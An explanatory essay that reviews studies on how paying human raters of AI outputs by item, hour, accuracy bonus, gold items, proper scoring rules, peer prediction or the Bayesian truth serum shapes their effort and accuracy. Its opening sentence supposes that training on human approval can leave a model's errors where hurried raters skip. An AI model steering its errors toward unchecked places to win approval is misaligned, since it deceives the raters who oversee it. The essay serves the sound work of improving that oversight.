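Training on human approval can exploit a shortage of time more systematically, because it may leave a model's remaining errors mostly in the places hurried raters tend to skip. A rater who checks half of a program would catch about half of the errors if they were spread evenly, but far fewer if training had left most of them in the other half.

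## Pay per item and pay per hour

Extra time helps only if raters use it, and the way a developer pays them affects whether they do. Suppose a rater on a piece rate earns w per item, whether or not her verdict is right. If she spends t minutes deciding and T minutes on overhead, such as opening the item and submitting the form, then

earnings per minute = w / (t + T).

Every minute of thought lowers this figure. If nobody checks her work and she cares only about money, she does best by guessing immediately. On an hourly wage she earns the same whatever t is, so she gains nothing by hurrying or by being careful, and she can spend part of the hour on something else.

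The coverage model for reading tasks gives an idea of how strong the incentive can be. Suppose each item asks which of two answers about a new 5,000-word story is right, overhead takes one minute, and the rater reads 238 words a minute:

| Reading time | Accuracy | Rater's hourly earnings at $2 an item | Developer's cost per item at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $120 | $0.25 |
| 3 minutes | 57% | $30 | $1.00 |
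| 9 minutes | 71% | $12 | $2.50 |
| 21 minutes | 100% | $5.45 | $5.50 |

At $2 an item, a rater who reads the whole story earns less than a twentieth as much per hour as one who guesses. Under hourly pay, the developer rather than the rater bears the cost of the time spent reading.

Workers don't follow this arithmetic exactly. In *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, Horton and Chilton (2010) let people choose how many simple tasks to do. Workers clearly responded to the pay per task but not to how long each task took. The formula therefore gives the direction of the incentive, but workers who give little thought to time may rush less than it implies.

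### Paying for what is easy to count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general economic account of this problem. It considers a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and concentrate on the tested skills.

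A simplified version of their model applies to rating. A rater divides her attention between quantity, q₁, and quality, q₂. The developer can count items but can't see quality, so he pays a fixed amount b plus a for each unit of q₁. The effort costs her C(q₁ + q₂), which depends only on the total. She chooses q₁ and q₂ to maximize

b + a·q₁ − C(q₁ + q₂).

If she moves a little attention from quality to quantity, the work is no harder for her and her pay rises. So if a is positive, she puts all her attention into quantity. If a is zero, she has no financial reason to prefer either, and as long as she is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, she may as well divide her attention as the developer asks. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even though items are easy to count and the rater would respond strongly to a piece rate.

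Rewarding quality as well would restore the balance between quantity and quality, but a poor measure of quality makes pay depend partly on luck. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker who dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept this uncertainty, and the amount grows with the noise in the measure. The harder quality is to measure, the weaker the reward for quantity should be.

They also point out that an employer can direct effort by restricting what else people do during working hours. These restrictions are hard to enforce on someone working from home, so the theory predicts more performance pay for home workers. A developer with remote raters therefore has a reason to pay by the hour, because quality is hard to measure, but also a reason to pay per item, because it is hard to know whether the raters are working.

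### Piece rates in other kinds of work

*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) is the best-known field study of piece rates. It covers the Safelite Glass Corporation, whose workers install car windshields. After the company switched from hourly pay to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44%, and profits rose too. Part of a gain like this can come from attracting more able workers rather than from extra effort.

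Safelite could easily tell when an installation was bad. According to Living Economics, a computer system traced each job to the installer, who had to fix shoddy work at his own expense. A rater who wrongly approves an AI model's answer seldom faces a similar penalty, because the developer usually doesn't find out.

Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, measured quality directly. They hired 60 university students in Shenzhen to type in questionnaires that other people had already entered and checked, so a computer could find almost every mistake. The students began on time-based pay. Halfway through the month, the researchers switched them all to a piece rate with fines for mistakes. A random half had a 50% chance of having their work checked each day, and the others had a 10% chance.

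Output rose under the piece rate. The increase was smaller with frequent checks, but quality improved. Every student switched on the same schedule, so practice could explain part of the change over time, but it is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups. The fines matter as much as the piece rate. If the chance of a check is 10% rather than 50%, a fine has to be five times as large to have the same expected cost to the worker.

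A piece rate can sometimes improve quality even without fines. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) hired temporary workers to prepare a charity's fundraising letters. Some earned a flat $9 an hour, while others earned $8 an hour plus $0.20 per envelope. The workers on the piece rate were about as productive and did better work. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues' explanation is that these workers took more care because they inferred that an employer who counts each person's envelopes can probably spot badly packed ones too. The job lasted only two days, and the effect might fade among raters who work on a project for months, since they have time to learn what the developer checks.

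Other field studies have found mixed results on whether piece rates lower quality, and Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest why the trade-off is hard to find. Researchers need good data on quality to detect it, but employers can usually use the same data to refuse to pay for bad work. Piece rates therefore do the least damage in the settings that are easiest to study. Judging long AI outputs is at the other extreme, since checking a verdict may cost more than the verdict itself.

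### Does higher pay buy better judgments?

A developer who pays more per item may get more work but not more accurate work. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found this in a 2009 experiment, which Watts describes in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*. They assigned people to one of three pay levels and had them put shuffled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order. People on higher pay completed more sets of images, but their accuracy was not measurably better. Mason and Watts suggested that people who earned more also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no better paid than the others.

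The Gazette describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy, whereas *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) describes a fixed payment for each completed task. If the payment was fixed, the earnings formula predicts the result. Doubling w doubles earnings at every speed, so guessing remains the best-paid strategy.

Later findings are mixed. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reports that most of the studies it reviews found no link between pay and quality. One exception compared $4, $8 and $10 an hour and generally got better results with higher pay. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites work in which quality rose with pay up to a point and then fell.

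Very high pay can make raters rush. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) analyzed survey answers from 148 Mechanical Turk workers. One worker said that people rush through extremely well-paid batches to do as many items as possible before others take them. A developer could prevent this by reserving a set number of items for each rater.

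Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* warns against applying it to work that nobody can score objectively. Workers may fear losing pay for a careless answer on a checkable task, but they have less reason to worry when they only have to say which of two poems they prefer.

### Experiments that change how raters earn their pay

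The form of payment can affect effort even when the amount is similar. Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with a quota, which paid workers only after they finished a bundle of tasks, and workers put in more effort under the quota.

Ikeda and Bernstein (2016), in *Pay It Backward*, tested a similar idea with 300 people in Japan over 20 days. A phone app sent participants a short survey when they were in an area with poor reception, and they had five minutes to accept it. Some earned 50 yen for each survey, while others earned 500 yen after every ten and nothing for an unfinished set. Bulk payment raised the share of surveys completed from 49% to 57%, without significantly changing correctness (89% in both groups) or completion time (50 seconds when paid per survey and 47 when paid in bulk). But the survey mostly asked participants where they were and how good their reception was, so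 more thought could hardly have improved the answers.

Mao and colleagues come closest to directly comparing hourly and per-item pay. They asked 356 Mechanical Turk workers to look for planets in graphs of stars' brightness. A planet passing in front of a star causes a small dip, and workers drew a box around each dip they saw. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they knew the right answers. They randomly assigned workers to be paid per graph, per box or per minute, and set the rates so that hourly earnings would be similar. Workers could do up to 200 graphs and stop whenever they liked.

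| Payment | Time per graph | Hourly earnings | Boxes that marked a real dip | Real dips found | Time inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0331 per graph | 21 s | $5.58 | 66% | 45% | 10% |
| $0.0197 per box | 28 s | $4.80 | 64% | 49% | 10% |
| $0.08 per minute | 35 s | $4.80 | 71% | 50% | 15% |

Workers paid by time spent 62% longer on each graph than workers paid per graph, or about 50% longer excluding idle time. They found more of the dips in the graphs and made fewer false marks. Each graph cost about 4.6 cents with time pay, 40% more than the 3.3 cents with pay per graph.

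Workers paid per box drew 1.9 boxes per graph, compared with about 1.4 in the other groups, and more of their boxes were wrong. A developer who pays raters for each bug they report could similarly expect fewer missed bugs but more false alarms.

The advantage of time pay is less certain than the table suggests. In a pilot with about 70 workers per group, workers paid by time took 27 seconds per graph and those paid per graph took 25, a difference of only 10%. The per-minute rate was the same in the second round, but workers paid by time took seven seconds longer per graph. Something other than pay must have changed, perhaps the mix of workers, since the pilot had attracted a lot of discussion on worker forums. Time pay also improved recall most on the easier graphs. On the hardest graphs, workers paid per box and unpaid volunteers found the most dips.

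There seems to be no comparable experiment on raters of language-model outputs. Results from graphs that take half a minute each are a poor guide to how raters would check a program that takes an hour. Longer items give raters paid per item more to gain by skimming, and give raters paid per hour more room to slow down. Finding out which effect is larger would require randomly assigning raters to the two kinds of pay and including long items with gold labels.

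### When the estimated time is too short

The two kinds of pay overlap, because developers often set a price per item by estimating how long each item takes. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) reports such a calculation for a project in which students labeled narratives in documents. In the pilot, student assistants earned an hourly wage. In the main study, four students each received a fixed €912.60 for 488 documents at an expected four minutes each and another 104 at ten minutes each. This adds up to about 50 hours, or €18.30 an hour.

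The students bear the risk that the estimate is wrong. If every document took 50% longer, the same payment would cover 75 hours at €12.20, less than the €13.52 that the research group pays its lowest-paid assistants. In general,

actual hourly wage = intended hourly wage × estimated time / actual time.

Under per-item pay, a rater earns the intended wage only by finishing within the estimated time. The estimate therefore acts as a soft time limit, since slower raters earn less per hour but are not cut off. It can push raters to hurry even when the developer sets a generous official limit.

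Unpaid work lowers the wage further. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that online workers spend 18 minutes on unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every paid hour. Suppose a developer sets a per-item rate meant to pay $15 an hour, but items take 50% longer than expected. A rater earns $10 for each hour of rating, or $7.69 an hour when unpaid time is included.

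Estimates of how long an item takes can be too low or too high. *POQue* (2022), a dataset about events in stories, set its prices from response times in pilots, aiming for $10 to $12 an hour. Pilot timings are better than guesses, but raters paid per item in a pilot already have a reason to hurry. If the developer prices the main study at their pace, careful raters earn less than intended. Raters' own reports of their time tend to be too high. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that workers overestimate it by 38%. Ikeda and Bernstein also overestimated, expecting their phone survey to take two to three minutes when participants finished it in under one.

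Mao and colleagues first set the price per graph from the pace of volunteers, assuming that each graph would take about 42 seconds. Paid workers took 25 seconds and earned $8.06 an hour instead of the intended $4.80. The researchers then cut the price by 41% to make the groups comparable, and the next workers took 21 seconds. A developer who keeps adjusting prices to recorded times could end up cutting the price repeatedly as workers speed up and check less each time.

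Paying a single price for items of different lengths encourages raters to skip or rush the long ones, even if the average hourly pay is right. Suppose half the outputs take two minutes to check and half take six, and the developer pays $1 each to reach $15 an hour. A rater earns $30 an hour on the short outputs and $10 on the long ones. She can earn more per hour by skipping the long outputs if the platform lets her, or by skimming them if it doesn't, even though they need the most time. Pricing each item by its length would reduce the problem, though a short proof can take longer to check than a long email.

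Many online workers can hardly afford to earn less per hour by working more carefully. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hara and others, which found that workers on Mechanical Turk earned $3.13 an hour on average, with a median of $1.77. The workers in Huang and colleagues' own survey wanted at least $13.72 on average before they would take a task. These figures come from a general marketplace for small tasks, so they are weak evidence about specialists' pay. Wen and colleagues' raters, for example, could earn $30 to $60 an hour judging answers about stories.

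People also disagree about which arrangement is fair. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) note that a flat rate per output can seem fair because everyone is paid the same for the same result. But it also pays the same for a guess as for an identical verdict reached after twenty minutes of reading. Díaz and colleagues give an example in which a developer sets pay for a batch at the equivalent of $25 an hour, so that workers feel less pressure to rush.

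### Reputation, further work and the cost of hourly pay

Piece rates would work far worse if every job were a one-off. A Mechanical Turk requester can reject poor work without paying for it, and each rejection lowers the worker's approval rate, which other requesters use to choose workers. Mao and colleagues deliberately paid regardless of quality, yet many of their workers stopped early because they doubted their work was good enough. Some feared their work would be rejected, and others didn't want to submit bad data.

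He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, used the prospect of more work as an incentive. Mechanical Turk workers labeled parts of 200 scientific abstracts in four batches of 50. After each batch, the researchers approved all submitted work, then ranked workers by how well their labels matched a researcher's on ten abstracts and how often they agreed with the majority. They inspected the lowest-ranked workers' labels and barred those who were consistently wrong or seemed to be spamming.

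The threat of removal works better when a rater has more to lose. Suppose a batch pays $150 and takes ten hours if she works carefully or five if she rushes, and she can earn $10 an hour elsewhere. Rushing gains her $50. If the project offers another 100 hours at $15, losing access costs her $5 an hour, or $500 in total, so rushing pays only if the chance of removal is below 10%. If only ten hours remain, losing access costs $50, and rushing pays unless removal is certain. The threat should therefore work best on long, well-paid projects and worst near the end of a contract.

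Honest raters also risk having their work rejected. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of online workers had at some point had work rejected or gone unpaid, often because the instructions were unclear. A rater who expects to be judged against the majority has a reason to give the popular answer even when a careful reading supports another. Setting a minimum time for each task doesn't solve this. Workers told Huang and colleagues that they often do something else until the time has passed.

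Hourly pay avoids the incentive to guess, but the developer has to pay for slow work and find a way to tell whether raters are working. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, workers on time pay were idle for 15% of the time, despite a warning after two minutes of inactivity and a cutoff after three. Heywood and colleagues found that strict checking under time pay seemed only to demotivate the students, and they recommend choosing workers carefully instead. Students who found the job meaningful typed more and made fewer mistakes.

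Many employers set a production target to discourage slow work, which creates much of the same pressure as a piece rate. US patent examiners, for example, grant more patents when their target leaves them fewer hours per application. A developer who pays by the hour but drops anyone who completes fewer than ten items an hour gives raters an average of six minutes per item. A rater who spends twenty minutes on a long output then has to work faster on the others.

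## Paying raters for accuracy

A piece rate rewards guessing, so a developer might pay extra for correct verdicts. Parrish and colleagues did this in their 90-second debate study, in which every item had two possible answers. Judges earned $0.15 per item and another $0.40 if they chose the right answer. A judge who spends 90 seconds on each item and is right 65% of the time completes 40 items an hour and earns

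40 × ($0.15 + 0.65 × $0.40) = $16.40.

Another judge might ignore the story and pick an answer at random every ten seconds. She is right half the time and completes 360 items an hour. If the items never run out, she earns

360 × ($0.15 + 0.50 × $0.40) = $126.

Parrish and colleagues kept the base payment low and the bonus high to discourage guessing, but a bonus alone cannot do this, however large it is. The guesser answers nine items in the time the careful judge takes to answer one, and careful work can at most double the accuracy of guessing. Without any base payment, the guesser would earn $72 an hour and the careful judge $10.40, and doubling the bonus would double both figures.

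A cap on items stops raters from earning more by rushing through extra items. With a limit of 100 items, the guesser earns $35 in 17 minutes and the careful judge earns $41 in two and a half hours. The careful judge now earns more in total, but only $6 for the extra 133 minutes, or $2.70 an hour. Raising that to $15 an hour would require a bonus of about $2.22 per correct answer.

The other option is to exclude guessers. In the debate study, judges first had to pass a reading test, which 249 of 400 applicants did. About one item in ten was a gold item, and Parrish and colleagues barred judges who scored below 60% on gold items after answering at least five. They barred 6.2% of the judges. A guesser who passed the reading test would earn about $17.50 from her first 50 items, before the researchers had enough gold answers to bar her, so exclusion deters her only if she has enough later work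 to lose.

### Experiments with accuracy bonuses

Developers can pay for accuracy without a gold label for every item. They mix gold items into the work and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. As long as raters can't tell which items are gold, they have a reason to take care over every item.

Bonuses like this sometimes work. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, had Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article with 20 deliberate typos. Everyone earned $0.50, and some were offered another $1 for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than workers offered no bonus (p = 0.042).

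Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more typos. Ho and colleagues suspect that these workers tried harder because they feared rejection and had more to lose. In support, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos when the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found at least one. Paying the bonus conditionally was still cheaper, at an average of $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

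The size of the bonus and the way the researchers described the target both mattered. A bonus of five cents made little or no difference. Workers who had to find 25% of the typos that others found caught 1.9 more typos than workers who had to find five, even though 25% of 20 is five. Workers given the percentage target didn't know how many typos there were and may have aimed higher to be safe.

Bonuses did not improve accuracy on every task. In a handwriting task, workers could earn the extra dollar by correctly transcribing 90% of the words in a gold item, but they were not significantly more accurate than workers without a bonus, who already got 95.2% of the words right and had little room to improve. Bonuses also did not help workers transcribe recordings of heavily accented speech.

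Ho and colleagues argue that a bonus improves accuracy only where more effort does. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, but workers who spent longer on the handwriting or the recordings did not do significantly better. These comparisons between workers are weak evidence, but the explanation fits the experiment in Nairobi, where offering students a month's income for a right answer didn't help those who lacked the insight a problem required.

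An earlier experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen, which compared fourteen ways of motivating Mechanical Turk workers, found less benefit from paying for accuracy. Horton and Shaw's *Epistemic Crowdsourcing* lists examples such as a warning that the researchers would review answers, a bet on one's own accuracy and a financial penalty for errors. According to Ho and colleagues, the bonus was only $0.03 on a base of $0.30, which may have been too little to notice. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) reports that two schemes stood out. One penalized workers for disagreeing with others, and the other was the Bayesian truth serum, which also scores answers against other people's. With fourteen schemes, a small advantage for one or two could be chance.

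Gold items can also teach. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, had workers draw boxes around every face in photographs containing 1 to 14 faces. After some photographs, workers saw the correct boxes beside their own, along with a score. The researchers measured accuracy by how closely the boxes matched, on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a missed face as zero:

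| Arrangement | Accuracy | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment, no feedback | 73.7 | 183 s |
| Small fixed payment plus a bonus for each correct box | 59.5 | 243 s |
| Feedback on one photograph in five, with a warning for poor work | 75.5 | 168 s |
| The same feedback, with a bonus for good work | 74.7 | 194 s |
| Improved feedback with a running score | 79.3 | 168 s |

Feedback raised accuracy without making workers slower. Replacing the warning with a bonus made no significant difference. A bonus for each correct box did much worse than a fixed payment, perhaps because workers didn't want to label twelve faces when the bonus was only promised.

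The improved version showed workers their current average and pay tier on screen, gave them more gold items after a mistake and removed their access after repeated failures. Some of the gain may come from removing weak workers rather than improving the others. Showing the answers also reveals which items are gold, and workers can warn each other about them.

### How raters respond to a pass mark

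*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes gold-item bonuses for language-model data as a contract between a company and a rater. The company can't observe the rater's effort, so it estimates it only from her answers to n gold items. It pays her a base amount, plus a bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark. The rater knows this rule and chooses her level of effort by weighing the pay she can expect against how burdensome the effort is.

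If the rater's effort were fixed above the pass mark, her risk of missing the bonus would shrink exponentially as the company added gold items. But a more precise test also lets her work less hard and still pass. Liu and colleagues prove that, even with the best pass mark and bonus, the risk shrinks only in proportion to

1 / √(n log n).

The company's loss from being unable to see effort directly shrinks at least this fast, and in the worst case no faster.

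A simplified version shows why. Suppose each gold item gives a score equal to the rater's effort e plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark for the average score is m. She passes with probability Φ(√n(e − m)). She stops adding effort when a little more would cost her as much as it adds to her expected bonus:

bonus × √n × φ(√n(e − m)) = cost of one more unit of effort,

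where φ is the height of the normal curve. If one more unit of effort costs as much as the bonus is worth, the results are:

| Gold items | Effort above the pass mark | Risk of missing the bonus | Risk if she kept the effort she chose with 25 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 2.1% | about 0.0001% |

Quadrupling the number of gold items cuts her risk by a little more than half, because she eases off as the test becomes more precise. To keep her working as hard, the company has to raise the pass mark as it adds gold items. It could instead pay her in proportion to her average result on the gold items. The company's loss then shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but Liu and colleagues point out that the company has less control over how hard she works.

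They also conclude that gold items should have clear answers and look like the other items. In one version of their model, a rater either judges an item attentively or flips a coin. If 98% of attentive raters prefer answer A, a rater who is attentive half the time chooses A 74% of the time, so the company can detect her lack of effort. If only 55% of attentive raters prefer A, she chooses it 52.5% of the time, and the company learns almost nothing about her effort.

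In an experiment on the recruitment site Prolific, 90 people compared pairs of AI responses and chose the safer one. Everyone earned £1, plus another £0.50 if they got both of their gold items right. For half the participants, the gold items looked like the others. Those who passed were right on 92.2% of the remaining items, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. For the other half, each gold item contained an instruction to choose a particular response, and the gap was smaller (90.3% versus 83.3%). Ordinary-looking gold items may therefore be better at identifying good raters. Because every participant could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more accurate.

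### Paying for stated confidence

Payment can also depend on how sure a rater is. A scoring rule sets the payment from the probability she states and whether the output turns out to be correct. The rule is proper if she expects to earn the most by stating the probability she really believes. One example is the quadratic rule. If she states a probability q that the output is correct, she earns

- 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if it is correct
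- 1 − q² dollars if it is wrong.

If she believes the probability is p, her expected payment is 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest when q = p. For a rater who believes it is 70%:

| Stated probability | Payment if correct | Payment if wrong | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used for debate judges is also proper, apart from its deduction for extra rounds.

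A proper rule rewards honesty, but it doesn't necessarily make effort worthwhile. A rater who reads nothing can state 50% every time and collect $0.75 per item, while one who works until she is 90% sure expects only $0.91. If the developer subtracts $0.75 from every payment, the guesser expects to earn nothing however many items she rushes through, and the careful rater expects $0.16. The developer could multiply all the payments until careful work is worth the rater's time. But a confident rater who is wrong would owe money, so she needs base pay to cover her losses.

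Wen and colleagues deliberately used a rule that is not proper. For the programming task, they paid $9 for a correct verdict with 100% confidence and $4 for one with 75% confidence. Raters who chose 50% got $2, as did those who were wrong with 75% confidence. Being wrong with 100% confidence still paid $1. If a rater thinks her verdict has a probability p of being right, she expects

- 1 + 8p dollars if she claims 100% confidence
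- 2 + 2p dollars if she claims 75%
- 2 dollars if she claims 50%.

Claiming 100% pays the most on average whenever p is above one in six. Even a rater who has no idea whether the program works can expect $5 from claiming 100%, compared with $2 from admitting doubt.

Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage raters from answering 50%, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. Raters' high confidence in wrong programs is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Comparing the model's outputs before and after training is more informative, because the same payments applied to both.

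### Paying raters for agreement

Scoring rules need a gold label for every item they score. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, consider a harder case, in which nobody can observe either the right answer or the rater's effort. Peer prediction handles this by scoring each rater's answers against other raters' answers. Suppose two raters judge the same four outputs:

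| Output | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Accept | Reject |

If the developer pays each rater $1 whenever the two agree, they earn $3 each. If both had accepted everything without reading, they would have earned $4 each.

When raters are paid for agreeing with each other, a lazy rater can earn more than a careful one, even if the other rater is honest. Suppose 90% of outputs are correct and careful raters are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two careful raters then agree on 68% of outputs. But a careful rater accepts 74% of outputs (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so someone who accepts everything agrees with her more often than another careful rater would.

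Dasgupta and Ghosh remove this reward by subtracting the agreement between the two raters' answers to different items. In the table, the raters agree on 75% of the outputs. If you compare each verdict by rater A with rater B's verdicts on the other three outputs, 5 of the 12 pairs match, or 42%. Their score is the difference, 33 percentage points. If both accept everything, they agree 100% of the time on the same outputs and 100% of the time on different ones, so their score is zero. Random answers also score zero on average. (This is a simplified version, since Dasgupta and Ghosh compare answers to items that only one of the two raters judged.)

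A developer can set the payment high enough to compensate raters for careful work. Suppose 70% of outputs are correct and careful raters are right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of shared outputs and about 53% of pairs of different outputs, and the difference gives a score of 0.15. If the developer multiplies the score by $2.50, each rater earns an average of $0.38 per output, or about $15 an hour at 90 seconds each. A guesser earns nothing on average, however fast she works. But a rater can gain or lose up to $2.50 on a single item, so the developer would need to average over many items.

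*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which Mechanical Turk workers played a repeated game in real time. Under some of the payment rules, players settled on uninformative equilibria, in which everyone gives answers that reveal nothing and no player can earn more by being honest alone. But in an experiment by Faltings and colleagues the same year, simple payment rules increased effort, and workers did not seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. The results may differ partly because the repeated game let players learn what the others were doing. Raters who work alone would find it harder to coordinate, but many share tips on forums.

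Peer prediction has also worked outside the laboratory. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared it with prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events, and found that the two performed similarly in online polls. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen) points to the success of the ESP Game, which rewards two players for describing an image with the same word. The players can't communicate and have thousands of words to choose from, so looking at the image is the easiest way to match. Raters who can only accept or reject an output can match more easily by accepting everything.

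### The Bayesian truth serum

Agreement with other raters is a poor goal when tastes differ. If a rater prefers the less popular of two poems, paying for agreement gives her a reason to lie. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this by rewarding answers that are more common than raters predict, whether or not they are popular.

Each rater gives her own answer and estimates what percentage of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

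log (share of raters who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. If 40% of raters choose an answer and the geometric mean of the predictions is 30%, everyone who chose it scores log(40/30), or 0.29 with natural logarithms. If the geometric mean is 50%, they score −0.22.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose raters who prefer poem A predict that 20% will choose B, and raters who prefer B predict that 45% will. Everyone knows that the two groups make these different predictions, and each rater treats her own prediction as accurate. The scores they expect are:

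| | Share choosing B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by a rater who prefers A | 20% | +0.07 | −0.16 |
| Expected by a rater who prefers B | 45% | −0.21 | +0.45 |
| Result if 35% choose B | 35% | −0.08 | +0.28 |

Each rater expects to score higher by answering honestly. She thinks the average prediction will underestimate how many raters share her answer, because it includes predictions from people who disagree with her. The raters who chose B score higher, although they are in the minority. The raters who chose A get a low score, but they had no reason to expect that lying would help.

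Prelec's proof assumes a large number of respondents who start from the same beliefs and update them correctly. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested whether the method works with people who don't meet these assumptions. They asked people which brands, films, scientific terms and other items they recognized. A third of the items did not exist. In one experiment, 117 students earned either a flat 25 cents per item or a payment based on the truth serum. Half of each group also got 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which rewarded exaggeration.

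| Payment | Claimed to recognize real items | Claimed to recognize invented items |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 58% | 24% |
| Truth serum | 54% | 13% |
| Flat, plus a reward for recognizing items | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum, plus a reward for recognizing items | 56% | 16% |

Some of this could come from the instructions, which told the truth-serum groups that honest answers score higher. Weaver and Prelec therefore gave 27 more people the same kind of payments without any explanation. These participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they did about as well as those who had received the explanation.

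The truth serum may also make people more careful. In another of the experiments, participants with truth-serum payments took 7 minutes 23 seconds over 72 items, and the others took 6 minutes 28 seconds. The difference is less than a second per item, so it is little evidence of whether raters paid this way would spend another ten minutes reading.

Truth-serum payments did not prevent honest mistakes either. More than half of the participants who received them claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because they confused it with "interjection". A rater who has fallen for a misleading argument would likewise report her mistaken belief honestly.

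### When raters share a shortcut

Payments based on other people's answers can also fail to get raters to read, because raters can coordinate on a feature that takes a second to check, such as length. Suppose two raters accept every output of more than 300 words and reject the rest, and half the outputs are that long. They agree on 100% of shared outputs and 50% of pairs of different outputs. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts the second figure from the first, so they score 0.50. At the earlier rate of $2.50, each earns $1.25 per output, more than three times as much as careful raters. The subtraction removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but raters can still earn money by following the same shortcut.

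Raters can do this without conspiring. In the 90-second debate study, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, and 4.2 points more likely for each additional quotation. If many raters share these habits, peer prediction will reward them for it.

The truth serum rewards shortcuts less but doesn't rule them out. Weaver and Prelec describe it as a zero-sum contest. A group that follows a shortcut therefore earns as much on average as an honest group, for less work.

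Mixing in gold items gives raters a reason to care about the right answer as well as each other's answers. Suppose one output in ten is a gold item, and raters who follow the length rule get 55% of these right while careful raters get 80%. A bonus for correct gold answers would have to be about $50 per gold item to make up for the difference in peer payments and the 90 seconds of reading. It would be cheaper to pay the peer-prediction score only to raters who do well enough on the gold items.

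This works only if the shortcut fails on the gold items, so they should include long outputs that are wrong and short ones that are right. Liu and colleagues use the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain as gold items. These have clear answers, but some may be obvious even to a rater who skims. If the reward model has learned to prefer long answers, the method could also select items on which the longer answer wins.

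## How long raters spend on each judgment

How much time a rater needs for an item depends partly on how much there is to read. Published judging times range from under eight seconds for labeling a generated text to about ten minutes for comparing two answers with references. Researchers recorded some of these times, but readers have to work out others from what the researchers paid.

### Times that researchers recorded

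In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to search the web and answer questions with references. Raters took about ten minutes on average to compare two answers to the same question. In the full procedure, they read each answer and its references, judged whether the references were trustworthy, and marked how well a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They did not have to research the facts themselves. They then rated the pair on several scales and gave an overall verdict. At that rate, the 21,548 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours. The raters were contractors who earned an hourly wage.

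*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) estimates reading time and judging time separately. The researchers trained a model to summarize books passage by passage. Raters took an estimated 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. To save reading time, they typically made three comparisons per passage. This should have cut the total to 2.3 minutes per comparison, but the recorded figure was 1.8. The three comparisons usually involved only three summaries, so raters didn't have to read new ones each time. These raters also earned an hourly wage. They took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book.

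In *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025), 64 people evaluated AI feedback on very short stories, many of which the researchers had damaged, for example by deleting a sentence. Raters spent a median of 82.3 seconds per item reading the story, writing their own feedback, reading the model's feedback and answering several multiple-choice questions. Their own feedback averaged only 56.5 characters, but having to write it gave them a reason to read the story carefully.

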